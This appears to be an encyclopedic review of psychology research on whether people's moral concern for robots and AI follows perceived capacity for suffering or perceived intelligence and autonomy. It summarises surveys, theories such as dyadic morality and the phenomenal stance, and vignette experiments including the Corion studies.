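# Perceived capacity for suffering and moral concern for robots and AI

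## Perceived feeling, perceived thinking and moral concern

Moral concern for robots and artificial intelligence (AI) is the sense that harm to a machine matters for the machine's own sake, and not just because somebody owns it. People sometimes show it when they hesitate to hit a robot, wince at one that seems to be in pain, or say that AI systems deserve protection. Psychologists study what this concern depends on. Two possible factors are perceived capacity for suffering, the degree to which a machine seems able to feel pain or distress, and perceived intelligence, the degree to which it seems good at thinking. A machine can easily seem to have one without the other, as when a chess program seems brilliant but unable to feel anything. Studies of what people perceive cannot show whether any machine can in fact suffer.

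In *Could You Kill a Robot Dinosaur?*, the robotics researcher Kate Darling (2021) describes buying a Pleo in 2008, a toy dinosaur with rubbery skin, big eyes and a sensor that detects when somebody tips it over. She urged a friend to hold it up by the tail to see what it would do. The toy squirmed and whimpered, and the whimper grew louder. Before long she asked him, with a nervous laugh, to put it down, and then she petted it and made comforting sounds. She knew exactly how its makers had programmed it to behave in the air, and she felt embarrassed.

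The toy was not clever, which suggests that its feelings, or the appearance of them, caused Darling's discomfort. But she had also named this Pleo and petted it a great deal, so fondness might explain her discomfort just as well. To separate such explanations, researchers first need a way to measure what mental capacities people think a thing has.

### Two dimensions of mind

Mind perception is the attribution of mental capacities to another being or thing. Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) point out that other minds are ultimately inaccessible, even with self-report and brain measurements, so people have to rely on how things seem to them.

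Much of the later research starts from *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007), a one-page article in *Science* that reports an online survey. Respondents saw photographs and short descriptions of 13 characters. Seven were living humans: a seven-week-old fetus, a five-month-old infant, a five-year-old girl, a woman, a man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, and the respondents themselves. The others were a frog, a pet dog, a wild chimpanzee, a dead woman, God, and a robot named Kismet. Respondents read that Kismet was a "sociable" robot that picks up social signals by sight and sound and responds with gaze, facial expression, posture and babbling.

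Each respondent chose a survey and compared the characters two at a time on a five-point scale. Most surveys were about a single capacity, such as feeling pain. In that survey, respondents rated whether the girl was more able to feel pain than the chimpanzee, less able, or equally able. The 13 characters made 78 pairs. Eighteen surveys each covered one capacity, and six others covered personal judgements, such as which character the respondent liked more. In total, 2,040 people completed 2,399 surveys.

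Gray and colleagues then averaged the answers to give each character a score on each capacity. Many of the scores rose and fell together. For example, characters that respondents thought could feel hunger also tended to score high on fear and pain. Factor analysis is a statistical method that replaces such scores with a few underlying ones. Here two underlying scores captured 97% of the variation.

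One dimension, experience, is the perceived capacity to feel. It covers 11 capacities: hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy. The other, agency, is the perceived capacity to plan, control oneself and act towards goals. It covers self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought.

Experience and agency are less distinct than their names suggest. Experience accounted for 88% of the variation and agency for 8%, so the capacities mostly increase together, from things with no mind to human adults. The supplement by Gray and colleagues lists each capacity's loading, a number that shows how closely it goes with each dimension. Hunger loads 0.97 on experience and 0.15 on agency, and self-control is nearly the reverse. Thought, however, loads 0.73 on agency and 0.68 on experience. The survey had no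 direct question about intelligence, and thought is the closest capacity to it. Evidence about agency is therefore only partly evidence about intelligence, and so is evidence about autonomy, which means setting one's own goals and acting without instruction. Other researchers dispute the number of dimensions and have proposed one, three or five.

According to Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, respondents rated the robot Kismet's agency between that of the young chimpanzee and that of the five-year-old girl, and its experience at about the level of the dead woman. They rated the infant high on experience and low on agency. God, like Kismet, scored higher on agency than on experience.

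### Moral agents and moral patients

Two of the personal judgements bear most directly on morality. In one survey, respondents said which of two characters they would find it more painful to harm. In another, respondents imagined that both characters had caused a person's death and said which deserved more punishment. Gray and colleagues compared the answers with the two dimensions using the correlation coefficient, *r*, which runs from −1 to 1. A value of 0 means that two sets of scores have no straight-line relation, and 1 means that they have a perfect straight-line relation in which both rise together.

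| Judgement | *r* with experience | *r* with agency |
|---|---|---|
| More painful to harm | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| More deserving of punishment | 0.22 | 0.82 |

Squaring *r* shows that experience accounts for about 72% of the differences between characters in people's reluctance to harm them, and agency for about 7%.

Gray and colleagues linked this pattern to an old distinction in ethics, which they trace to Aristotle. A moral agent can do right or wrong and be held responsible for it, while a moral patient can have right or wrong done to it. Gray and Wegner (2009) call these capacities moral agency and moral patiency in *Moral Typecasting*. A healthy adult has both. An infant is a patient but hardly an agent, since people can wrong a baby but it is pointless to blame one. Moral agency differs from agency in the survey, which is a perceived mental capacity, although the 2007 result suggests that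 people infer one from the other. In Harvard Gazette's *What does it mean to have a mind?* (2007), Kurt Gray applied the idea to the man in a vegetative state, saying that people who see him as having feelings will find it wrong to end his life support. By the same reasoning, people might blame Kismet, which they saw as having middling agency and almost no experience, but would not pity it.

The correlations are based on 13 characters, only one of them a machine, so they mostly describe how people regard humans and animals. The difference between 0.85 and 0.26 was narrowly statistically significant (z = 2.10, where 1.96 is enough). The respondents were volunteers, 64% of them women and 70% Christian, with an average age of 30. *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it*, a later experimental paper, criticizes the question itself on the grounds that it is unclear what it means to "harm"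 something that cannot feel pain.

The survey also asked respondents which of two characters they would save from an event that would destroy all trace of both, and which they would rather make happy. Both questions seem to measure moral concern. Later accounts often overlook that the answers correlated with perceived agency as well as perceived experience, as did liking a character and thinking it had a soul (*r* between 0.38 and 0.72 across the four judgements). Perceived experience predominated in judgements about hurting a character, but much less in judgements about saving one.

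### How researchers measure concern

The choice of question matters even more in studies that go beyond surveys. Six kinds of measure are common, and factors other than concern can affect each one.

| Measure | What researchers record | What else can affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated wrongness | Ratings of how wrong it would be to harm the machine | Respect for property; a wish to give the decent answer |
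| Support for rights | Agreement that law or policy should protect it | Views about law, precedent and the cost to people |
| Choice with a cost | Whether participants give up money or some other good to spare it | The size of the cost; what else is at stake |
| Hesitation | The delay before someone obeys an order to hit it or switch it off | Surprise; fear of breaking equipment |
| Empathy | Reported pity or distress at its treatment | Vivid staging; people pity characters in films too |
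| Brain response | Brain activity while someone watches it come to harm | Attention; how closely the scene resembles a human injury |

Participants in a workshop that Darling ran with Hannes Gassert at a conference in Geneva were reluctant to hurt robots that they agreed could not feel. About 30 adults, in five groups, named and dressed up five Pleos, and the organisers then told them to punish the robots physically. Nobody would hit one with any force, even after assurances that damage was fine. One participant took out a Pleo's batteries to spare it pain. A man took a hatchet to his own group's Pleo only after the organisers threatened to destroy all five. In the discussion afterwards, most participants called legal protection for robots ridiculous, and everyone agreed that a Pleo was an unfeeling machine. Darling herself says the workshop was not science. It had no comparison group, and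 the earlier play and costume-making may have produced much of the reluctance.

Measures of moral concern can disagree even when people answer honestly. Pity can arise within a second or two, without any belief behind it. Judging an act wrong involves reflection, and someone who pities a toy may then decide that nothing bad is happening to it. Support for legal rights involves a further step, because someone can think an act cruel and still not want a law against it. A person may also favour protection for AI systems on principle but feel nothing for a particular chatbot. Studies that find people care about a machine should therefore state how they measured that concern.

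### Correlation, manipulation and effect size

Even if reluctance to harm a character is a good measure of concern, its correlation of 0.85 with perceived feeling does not show what causes what. Perceiving feeling in a character may have made people reluctant to harm it. Or they may already have been fond of certain characters and credited them with feeling as a result. Something else, such as a small body and a helpless look, may also have produced both.

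Random assignment is a way round the problem. In a vignette experiment, researchers randomly assign participants to read different descriptions and then ask everyone the same questions. This spreads fondness for robots and all other prior attitudes about evenly across the groups, so any difference in the answers beyond what chance would produce must come from the descriptions. For example, in the four experiments in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026), 2,702 people read about an AI that was autonomous, sentient (able to sense and feel), both, or neither.

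Random assignment can show that a description of a machine affected moral concern, but not that it did so through the perception the researchers had in mind. Pauketat and colleagues found that describing an AI as sentient also made it seem more autonomous, and that this effect was larger than the effect of describing it as autonomous on how sentient it seemed. This is a serious problem for the whole field, because if a sentence about pain also makes a robot seem smarter, either perception could explain a rise in concern. Careful experimenters therefore ask participants how much feeling and how much thinking they see in the machine, and check that only the intended rating changed.

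Researchers often compare results across studies using Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of answers within the groups. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, the experimenters led one group to see a mind in an AI. That group's average rating of the AI's mind was 2.98, with a spread (standard deviation) of 1.22. The control group's average was 2.14, with a spread of 1.00. The difference is 0.84 and the combined spread is about 1.12, so *d* is 0.75. If the ratings in both groups follow similar bell curves, the average person in the first group gave a higher rating than about 77% of the control group. By a common convention, which Ladak and colleagues follow, a *d* of 0.8 or more is large and one between 0.5 and 0.8 is medium.

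Cohen's *d* doesn't measure absolute levels. Making a machine seem very slightly able to feel, rather than completely numb, produces a large *d* if nearly everyone's answers shift in the same way. The size of *d* also depends on how forceful the descriptions were. In the same experiment, the manipulation raised perceived experience (*d* = 0.90) more than perceived agency (*d* = 0.49). If a vivid passage about suffering raises concern more than a flat sentence about problem-solving, the writing may explain the difference.

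### What would count as an answer

Moral concern depends on perceived feeling rather than perceived thinking if it rises when a machine seems more able to feel but no more intelligent, and does not change when the machine seems more intelligent but no more able to feel. People should then give more protection to an unintelligent robot that seems easily hurt than to a highly intelligent program that seems to feel nothing. Given how the Pleo workshop turned out, the evidence would be much stronger if people showed this pattern in their hesitation and in choices that require a sacrifice, as well as in questionnaires.

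The reverse result would be that people's concern for a machine rises as it seems more intelligent, even though they still believe it feels nothing, and rises little or not at all when it seems to feel more but its perceived intelligence stays the same. The belief that it feels nothing has to hold because people may assume that a very intelligent machine also has feelings, and if their concern rises only for that reason, they are still responding to perceived feeling. Both results assume that one of the two perceptions determines concern. Rival accounts, which attribute concern to a machine's looks or its relationship with its owner, would gain support if concern changed while both perceptions stayed the same.

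## Why concern might follow feeling, and why it might not

The 2007 survey of 13 characters linked reluctance to harm with perceived feeling, and psychologists and philosophers disagree about why. Five accounts bear most directly on machines. Their authors mostly had people and animals in mind, so the implications for robots and AI systems are often inferences from the theories, not claims their authors made.

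### Dyadic morality: a wrong needs a sufferer

Gray, Young and Waytz (2012), in *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality*, propose that all moral judgement rests on one mental template, in which one mind (the agent) intentionally makes another (the patient) suffer. They call this pair the moral dyad. The template describes what people think of as a typical wrong, so some wrongs, such as burning a flag, can have no obvious victim, just as some dogs lack the fur, tail or bark that people associate with dogs.

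The argument for machines is that people can see a robot as wronged only if they see it as a moral patient, something that can suffer. Concern therefore requires that people think the robot can feel, whereas perceived intelligence only makes it a candidate for blame. Gray, Young and Waytz give the example of corporations, which people see as able to plan but hardly able to feel, and which have responsibilities but few rights. On this account, people would treat a highly intelligent AI that seemed unable to feel in much the same way as they treat a company.

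In one study, about 100 participants from various cultures each named a morally wrong act, and just over half (51%) named murder, rape or some other direct harm. In another, participants read about somebody burning a flag and then rated how painful it is to cut a finger or stub a toe. Those who condemned the flag burning more also rated the injuries as more painful, but they did not rate vinegar and tinned sardines as any more disgusting. Gray, Young and Waytz conclude that seeing a wrong brings suffering to mind even when nobody has been hurt. The food ratings rule out a general tendency to rate everything unpleasant more harshly, but the result could still arise because people who are sensitive to pain also condemn more.

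Two further parts of the theory complicate its prediction for machines. The first is dyadic completion, the tendency of people who see one of the template's two places filled to fill the other. Somebody who watches a man kick a robot with obvious malice may therefore come to see the robot as a victim, in which case perceived feeling would be the result of the moral judgement rather than its cause. The second is moral typecasting, the tendency to see others as either agents or patients. People see heroic agents, for instance, as better able to withstand pain. If they typecast machines too, a highly capable AI should seem harder to hurt than a clumsy one, and extra intelligence could even reduce concern.

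The best-known objection is that people condemn acts that harm nobody. Many still reject incest between siblings after hearing that both used contraception and enjoyed it, and they cannot say why. Gray, Young and Waytz reply that people may react to a harm they explicitly deny, just as a visitor on a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon may be terrified while knowing that she is safe. The reply is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test on machines. If someone says that a toy dinosaur feels nothing and still refuses to hit it, a defender of the theory can always answer that the person perceives its pain without admitting it. Testing that answer would require a measure of the perception that is separate from the refusal.

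The victim of cruelty to a robot may also be someone other than the robot. Coeckelbergh (2018), in *Why Care About Robots?*, discusses an argument that goes back to Kant, who held that a man who has his old dog shot when it can no longer work damages his own humane qualities. By the same argument, cruelty to a robot is bad for the character of the person who commits it. People who accept this can call kicking a robot wrong without any concern for the robot, so ratings of wrongness alone are weak evidence for the dyadic account.

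### The phenomenal stance: two ways of regarding a thing

The philosopher Daniel Dennett observed that the easiest way to predict a chess computer's moves is to treat it as if it wanted to win and believed its queen was in danger. He called this the intentional stance. In *The Phenomenal Stance* (2006), Philip Robbins and Anthony Jack argue that seeing something as able to feel relies on different psychological abilities, and that moral concern goes with seeing it this way. For example, a player can work out what a chess program "wants" without wondering what losing is like for it.

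If the two abilities are separate, one should sometimes be weak while the other is intact. Robbins and Jack looked for such cases in autism and psychopathy. Gray, Young and Waytz describe a later survey with a similar pattern. Members of the public answered questions about the minds of various characters and about their own personalities. Respondents with more autistic traits attributed less agency to adult humans but no less experience. Respondents with more psychopathic traits attributed less experience to adults, children and animals. These are correlations between questionnaire answers, and the two groups of traits differ in many other ways, so the results support the separation but do not prove it.

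If concern follows perceived feeling, everyday talk about machines would be a poor guide to concern. Saying that a chatbot "thinks", "knows" or "wants" something is a convenient way to predict what it will do. People have more reason to talk this way about a more intelligent system, but no more reason to care about it. Signs of feeling should produce concern even when nobody is to blame, as when a robot whimpers under a fallen shelf.

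### Two sources: intelligence counts as well

Philosophers have long disagreed about what gives a being moral standing, the status of something that others can wrong. Some emphasise experience, while others emphasise agency, in the sense of a complex mental life and way of living. In *The Two Sources of Moral Standing*, Sytsma and Machery (2012) suggest that this division reflects how ordinary people judge. They argue, based on a series of experiments, that people treat experience and agency as independent cues to moral standing. This implies that people can grant some standing to an AI that seems sophisticated even if it seems to feel nothing, which the dyadic account and the phenomenal stance both rule out.

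Coeckelbergh, a philosopher, doubts that this would work for machines. Against the proposal that a robot could qualify as a moral patient by being interactive, autonomous and adaptable, he argues that most people would still see a machine that feels nothing when somebody "abuses" it. He offers no data for this claim about what people would think.

The clearest evidence that intelligence affects moral concern comes from research on animals. Piazza and Loughnan (2016), in *When Meat Gets Personal, Animals' Minds Matter Less*, asked 59 Americans to imagine that scientists on another planet had discovered a species called trablans. Half read that trablans were intelligent and inquisitive, used tools and learned simple rules. The other half read that trablans lacked these qualities. One of the scientists then suggested hunting them to stretch the expedition's food, which was already sufficient.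 Among those who read about intelligent trablans, 93.5% voted against hunting, compared with 60.7% of the others. They also rated the trablans' moral standing higher, a large effect (*d* = 0.84).

Piazza and Loughnan suspected that people use such information only when doing so requires them to give up nothing. In their second experiment, 143 British people who ate pork read about pigs, tapirs (mammals that people eat in parts of Asia and South America) or trablans. Apart from the animal's name, the text was the same for each animal, and it described the animal as either cleverer or less clever than dogs. In the third experiment, 117 people read about pigs. Some gave their own views, and others predicted the views of John, a dog owner whose favourite food is bacon. Participants in both experiments answered five questions on scales from 0 to 100, such as how guilty they (or John) would feel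 about eating the animal.

| Animal and point of view | Moral standing if unintelligent | Moral standing if intelligent | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs, own view (second experiment) | 43.7 | 52.7 | 0.38 |
| Tapirs, own view | 62.2 | 78.3 | 0.71 |
| Trablans, own view | 54.4 | 77.2 | 1.06 |
| Pigs, own view (third experiment) | 33.5 | 42.9 | 0.40 |
| Pigs, as John would see them | 29.3 | 59.6 | 1.29 |

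Piazza and Loughnan conclude that intelligence does not affect the moral standing of animals that people eat themselves, but their data support only a weaker claim. Intelligence raised the standing of pigs by about nine points in each of the first two experiments, and the samples were too small to detect an effect of that size reliably. The second experiment directly tested whether intelligence mattered less for pigs than for the other animals, and the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.32). The third experiment gave a clearer result, which a further study with 168 participants replicated, but it compared people's own reactions with their guesses about John, a bacon lover. It shows that people expect John to be more troubled by clever pigs than they say they are themselves.

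This work is limited as evidence about machines in two ways. The experimenters asked participants how intelligent the animal seemed but not how much it could suffer, so the clever trablans may have gained protection because they also seemed more sensitive. People also generally assume that animals feel something, so intelligence may raise the moral standing of a creature that already has some but give none to a computer that seems to have no feelings.

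Piazza and Loughnan think that people's reluctance to apply the information to their own dinner could also affect their judgements about animals in medical research, although they draw no firm conclusion. By analogy, someone who relies on an AI system all day has a motive to ignore signs that it matters morally, whether of intelligence or of feeling. If an experiment finds that intelligence makes no difference to concern, its participants may have thought intelligence irrelevant, or they may have preferred not to think about it.

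### Harmfulness: dangerous things lose standing

People also care less about animals that seem vicious. In *Cruel nature* (2014), Piazza, Landy and Goodwin argue that a harmful disposition affects moral standing separately from the capacity to feel or to think, and is at least as important. They ran four online surveys of Americans, according to Faunalytics' *Cruel Nature*, a summary for animal advocates. Respondents judged photographs of real animals in one survey, an invented alien species in another, and a stray dog in their neighbourhood in the other two.

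The surveys separated a harmful disposition from the ability to act on it, and only the disposition reduced moral standing. This effect mainly reflected concern for human welfare. A factory robot that could crush a person but does not seem hostile should therefore lose no moral standing, while a chatbot that seems malicious should lose some even if it can do little damage.

Perceived threat matters more for AI than for most animals, because many people already see AI as dangerous. Pauketat and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 48% of American adults agreed that AI is a likely cause of human extinction, and earlier research in which describing a robot as autonomous made it seem more threatening. Describing an AI as independent and capable could therefore raise its moral standing by making it seem sophisticated, but also lower it by making it seem dangerous. These effects might cancel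 out, leading a researcher who had not asked about threat to wrongly conclude that autonomy is irrelevant. Perceived feeling may also make an AI seem more dangerous. Pauketat and colleagues cite work in which an AI with both cognitive and emotional capacities seemed scarier than an AI with only one of the two.

### The social reflex: responding without believing

The accounts so far assume that people first form an impression of what a thing is like and then care about it or not. In the 1990s the communication researchers Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued that people often respond to computers socially without forming such an impression first. Their approach is known as "computers are social actors". As Pauketat and colleagues describe it, social cues from any source, living or not, trigger automatic social habits with roots in human evolution. The response is unconscious, unlike anthropomorphism,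 in which people intentionally attribute human features to something. Later research suggests that the habits may develop with repeated exposure and depend on how novel the technology is.

A whimper or a pair of big eyes should then produce concern whatever people believe about the machine's mind. That would explain why participants in the Geneva workshop would not hit their toy dinosaurs, even though they agreed that the toys felt nothing. It also fits reactions to a video in which Boston Dynamics staff kicked their robot dog, Spot, to show that it could regain its balance. One commenter quoted by Coeckelbergh knew that Spot was a robot but still wrote, "Kicking a dog, even a robot dog, just seems wrong".

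The same cues probably also make a machine seem able to feel, so the social-reflex account and the accounts based on feeling often predict the same behaviour. The social-reflex account would be supported if a cue changed how people treat a machine without changing their ratings of its feelings, or before they could have formed any belief. Quick reactions such as hesitation are therefore a better test of the social-reflex account than questionnaires, which give people time to correct themselves.

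Coeckelbergh goes further and questions whether judgements about a thing's properties come before moral standing. Moral philosophers usually start from the premise that all conscious beings have rights, then decide whether an entity has rights by asking whether it is conscious. In his view, moral standing comes from a relationship, shaped by how the thing looks and how people talk about it and to it. If this also describes how people think, someone may name a robot, grow attached to it, and only then say that it has feelings.

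### How many dimensions of mind do people see?

Contrasting feeling with intelligence assumes that people judge the two separately, which researchers dispute. Tzelios, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception*, asked people to judge a wide range of humans, animals and other entities. Most respondents in the 2007 survey had rated a single capacity, but Tzelios and colleagues had the same participants make all the judgements and varied the method of measurement. Across four studies, a single dimension described the results best. This resembles an older view that minds lie on one scale from a rock to a human adult, with rights and responsibilities both increasing along it. Gray, Young and Waytz attribute that view to Dennett and reject it.

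If people see only more or less mind, a machine that seems more intelligent will usually seem more sensitive too, and asking which of the two moral concern follows loses much of its point. But even if one dimension describes the differences between many entities, the capacities need not always move together within each one. Height and weight rise together from mice to dogs to horses, so a single dimension, size, describes nearly all the differences between them, yet a dog can gain weight without growing taller. Similarly, an experiment may be able to make a robot seem more sensitive but no more intelligent, though the finding of Tzelios and colleagues is a reason to expect this to be difficult.

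Kara Weisman, Carol Dweck and Ellen Markman divided mental capacities differently in *Rethinking People's Conceptions of Mental Life* (2017). They asked people about the mental capacities of particular entities, including a robot and a beetle, and looked at which capacities people attributed together. They found three groups, which they called body, heart and mind. Body includes hunger and pain. Heart includes embarrassment, pride and love, along with self-restraint and telling right from wrong. Mind includes remembering and communicating, along with seeing and detecting sounds. Hunger and pain both belong to experience, but heart and mind each include capacities from both experience and agency.

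On this evidence, "feeling" is too broad a term. A robot that flinches when somebody pinches its rubber skin seems to have a body capacity, while a chatbot that says it is lonely seems to have a heart capacity, and people might protect one and not the other. A machine with a microphone could also count as sensing without seeming to suffer. Experiments that describe an AI as able to "sense and feel" combine all of these, so if concern rises, we can't tell which of them mattered.

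The number of dimensions also varies with who is judging and what they judge. *The Minds of God(s) and Humans* (Willard and McNamara, 2019) reports the same two dimensions, agency and experience, among American adults and Canadian students. Among Fijians, it reports a third, concerning social relationships. *Beliefs About the Development of Mental Life* reports that American adults, when thinking about infants and children, separated social connection (such as love and humour) from negative emotion (such as distress and frustration). They still distinguished bodily sensation from thinking in every version of that analysis.

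Standard surveys also ask about biological capacities such as hunger, which hardly anybody attributes to a robot. Takahashi, Ban and Asada (2016), in *Semantic Differential Scale Method Can Reveal Multi-Dimensional Aspects of Mind Perception*, avoided this problem by having people place entities on scales between opposite words. They found two dimensions, emotion and intelligence, which corresponded to experience and agency. So the contrast between feeling and intelligence holds up reasonably well when the questions suit machines, although the two are correlated and feeling probably has more than one part.

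Some of the five accounts are compatible. The 2015 review *Experimental Approaches to Moral Standing* names the capacity to suffer, intelligence or autonomy, and an entity's disposition as the three main influences on moral standing. The accounts differ most over a machine that seems intelligent but unable to feel.

| Account | Machine that seems to feel but thinks poorly | Machine that seems intelligent but numb | What else should change concern |
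|---|---|---|---|
| Dyadic morality | Concern | Blame, with little or no concern | A cruel attacker, who makes the machine seem to suffer |
| Phenomenal stance | Concern | No concern, however useful it is to talk of its "wants" | Signs of feeling, even with nobody to blame |
| Two sources | Concern | Some concern | A complex mental life or way of living |
| Harmfulness | Concern, unless it seems hostile | Some concern, unless it seems hostile | A threatening disposition, but not mere strength |
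| Social reflex | Concern if it gives social cues | Concern if it gives social cues | Voice, face and movement, whatever people believe |

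## Experiments that describe a machine as feeling or as acting for itself

A vignette experiment can describe a machine that seems intelligent but unable to feel, so researchers can study how people would treat it without building it. The participants, however, respond to a few sentences and never meet the machine.

### Lethal experiments on monkeys and aliens

Sytsma and Machery hold that agency and experience each give a being moral standing. By agency they mean a complex mental life and way of living, which is closer to intelligence than to autonomy. They tested their view by asking people whether experiments that kill living creatures would be acceptable, and they varied what people read about the creatures' minds. Theriault and Young (2014) summarise the results in *Taking an "Intentional Stance" on Moral Psychology*.

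| Subjects of the experiment | Effect of agency on opposition | Effect of experience on opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Monkeys | None | Raised it |
| A newly discovered alien race | Raised it | None |
| A single alien | Raised it | Raised it slightly |

The monkey result agrees with the 2007 survey, in which people were more reluctant to harm those they saw as more able to feel. The alien results do not, and they are hard to reconcile with the dyadic account and the phenomenal stance, because people protected clever aliens whether or not the aliens could feel.

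Theriault and Young suggest that experience counts for more when people judge an individual than when they judge a group. In research they describe, people found it odd to say that a company feels depressed, although students in Hong Kong were more willing than American students to attribute feelings to groups. This could explain why experience mattered a little for one alien but not for a whole alien race. It does not obviously explain the results for monkeys. Perhaps people already have a settled idea of how clever monkeys are, which a short text cannot change, but have no such idea about aliens. The question people were asked may also have affected the results. Killing a creature painlessly still ends its plans and its way of life, so agency may matter more for killing than for hurting.

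An unfamiliar AI system resembles the aliens in that people must rely on what they are told about it. But, as with the trablans, participants may have assumed that the aliens felt something, whatever the text said.

Theriault and Young also ask why agency should protect a being, given that agency arouses no pity. They tentatively suggest that people take a rational being's wishes seriously. If a rational adult complains of mistreatment, others should either address the complaint or justify ignoring it, whereas a parent can overrule a child who calls broccoli mistreatment. They cite an example from Sytsma and Machery, the debate among Spanish scholars in 1550 and 1551 over whether Spain could rightfully enslave the Indigenous peoples of the Americas. The scholars argued about how civilised those peoples were, not about their capacity to suffer. If this is how agency works, an AI might gain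 moral standing by seeming rational and objecting to its treatment, even among people who think it feels nothing.

### Sacrificing a robot to save people

Sari Nijssen, Markus Paulus and colleagues (2019) gave participants a dilemma in which sacrificing one individual would save a group of injured people. The individual was a human, a humanoid robot, or a robot that was plainly a machine. The researchers humanised the humanoid robot to varying degrees. Unlike a rating of wrongness, the dilemma made participants weigh concern for the robot against saving people, though only hypothetically.

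Radboud University's *What is the value of a robot life?* (2019) reports that the more human a robot seemed, the less willing participants were to sacrifice it. This happened when the researchers presented the robot as a conscious being with its own thoughts, experiences, pain and emotions. Because that description combines thinking with feeling, comparing it with a plain description of a machine cannot show which of the two mattered. Paulus, one of the researchers, emphasises the feelings, as does the paper's title, *Saving the Robot or the Human? Robots Who Feel Deserve Moral Care*.

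The main finding is that participants were less willing to sacrifice a robot when it was humanised, which does not mean that people in general prefer robots to humans. According to *Robot saved, people take the hit*, a press release from LMU, the Munich university where Paulus works, many participants who learned of the robot's supposed emotions were ready to sacrifice the injured people to spare it. But "many" could still be a minority. If, hypothetically, 5% of participants spared a plain machine and 20% spared a humanised one, one could fairly say that many chose the humanised robot over people, yet four in five would still have saved the people.

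Nijssen later qualified this in *A 'sweet' robot?*, an article on the Dutch news site IO+. She explains that adults are more inclined to save a robot that looks human, but that they distrusted such a robot when their own life needed saving. People may therefore be more generous to a robot when strangers would be harmed.

### Corion, a fictional assistant

The most thorough experiments of this kind are by Pauketat and colleagues, who wrote descriptions of a "smart artificial assistant" called Corion. They first ran three pilot studies with 374 American adults to find out what people understand by autonomy and sentience, and to test the descriptions. Each of the four experiments then recruited a different group of American adults on Prolific, a website for paid research participants.

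In Experiment 1, everyone read that Corion performs calculations, solves problems, and searches for and summarises information. One group then read seven statements about its autonomy, such as that it can turn itself on at any time and acts completely independently. They also read a story in which a cool breeze cools the room, and Corion turns itself on, gives up its calculations and decides to read about wind and heat. The other group read seven matching denials and a story in which the breeze arrives while Corion is off, and Corion stays off until somebody needs a calculation.

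Experiment 2 had the same structure but concerned sentience. In one version, Corion has unlimited sensing capacities and a wide range of moods, and the breeze gives it intense pleasure. In the other, it senses nothing and has no moods, and the breeze does not affect it.

Participants in both experiments next read about Corion's day at work. The morning goes well, but in the afternoon the boss blames Corion for a mistake and makes it work overtime while its colleagues stop working. Participants then rated Corion and answered questions about robots and AI in general.

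| Outcome | What the questions were about | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived autonomy | Corion's ability to control itself and decide its own goals | 0–100 |
| Perceived sentience | Corion's ability to feel pain and perceive with its senses | 0–100 |
| Mind perception | Corion's feelings and its analytical thinking | 0–100 |
| Moral treatment | Whether robots and AIs deserve respect; whether damaging them without consent is wrong | 1–7 |
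| Scope of justice | Whether considerations of fairness apply to robots and AIs | 1–7 |
| Perceived harm | Whether robots and AIs may harm people, including future generations | 1–7 |
| AI caution | Support for bans on advanced AI development | 1–7 |

Only moral treatment and scope of justice measure moral concern, and neither mentions Corion, the invented assistant. Both measure views of robots and AIs in general, which a one-page story about a single assistant may not be enough to change. The wording may also slightly favour autonomy, because "respect" and "consent" suit a being with a will of its own better than one that only feels pain.

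### One capacity at a time

Experiment 1 had 254 participants after exclusions. Those who read about an autonomous Corion rated its autonomy, on average, at 75 on a 100-point scale, compared with 12 in the other group. They also gave higher ratings for moral treatment (*d* = 0.44) and scope of justice (*d* = 0.33), but the difference in moral treatment was modest, at about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale.

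Among the 256 participants in Experiment 2, perceived sentience averaged 69 for those who read about a sentient Corion and 6 for the others, so the description raised perceived sentience about as much as the one in Experiment 1. Its moral effects were smaller. Scope of justice rose (*d* = 0.26), and the rise in moral treatment just missed statistical significance (*d* = 0.24, *p* = 0.054).

Autonomy therefore had the larger moral effects when the researchers varied one capacity at a time, which is the opposite of what the dyadic account predicts. But chance could easily have produced the difference. The two figures come from separate samples, and with about 250 people in an experiment, each *d* has a margin of error of roughly 0.25 in either direction.

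### Both capacities at once

In Experiment 3, Pauketat and colleagues combined the two sets of statements. Each of 741 participants read about a Corion that was autonomous, sentient, both or neither, so those who read that it was autonomous also read explicitly whether it could feel. Experiment 4 repeated this with 1,451 people and left out the words "autonomy" and "sentience" as labels, in case the labels themselves brought other ideas to mind. (The paper lists 114 people excluded from one group in Experiment 4 for failing an attention check, but its totals add up only if the number was 14.)

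Pauketat and colleagues report these results as *F* statistics, which compare the variation between groups with the variation within them. For Experiments 3 and 4, the table converts *F* to Cohen's *d* using the approximation *d* ≈ 2√(*F*/*N*), which applies when the *N* participants fall into roughly equal groups.

| Experiment | Participants | Moral treatment: autonomy | Moral treatment: sentience | Scope of justice: autonomy | Scope of justice: sentience |
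|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | 0.44 | – | 0.33 | – |
| 2 | 256 | – | 0.24 | – | 0.26 |
| 3 | 741 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 1,451 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.24 |

In Experiment 3, a Corion that was only sentient received a higher average moral treatment rating than one that was only autonomous, but the difference was small, at about 0.19 standard deviations with a margin of error of about 0.20. In Experiment 4, which had almost twice as many participants, the difference was less than 0.04 standard deviations.

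The figures for Experiments 3 and 4 average over two situations. The figure for autonomy, for example, averages its effect on a Corion that feels nothing and its effect on one that already feels. In Experiment 4, the effect of one capacity clearly depended on whether the other was present (an interaction). The approximate effect in each situation can be calculated from the published *F* statistics.

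| Change to Corion (Experiment 4) | Moral treatment (*d*) | Scope of justice (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy added, when it feels nothing | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Sentience added, when it is not autonomous | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Autonomy added, when it is already sentient | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Sentience added, when it is already autonomous | 0.12 | 0.07 |

Either capacity alone raised concern by a similar amount, and having both raised it almost no further. Pauketat and colleagues had predicted that a Corion with both would receive the most moral consideration, but on these measures it did not. The Corion with neither received significantly less than the other three.

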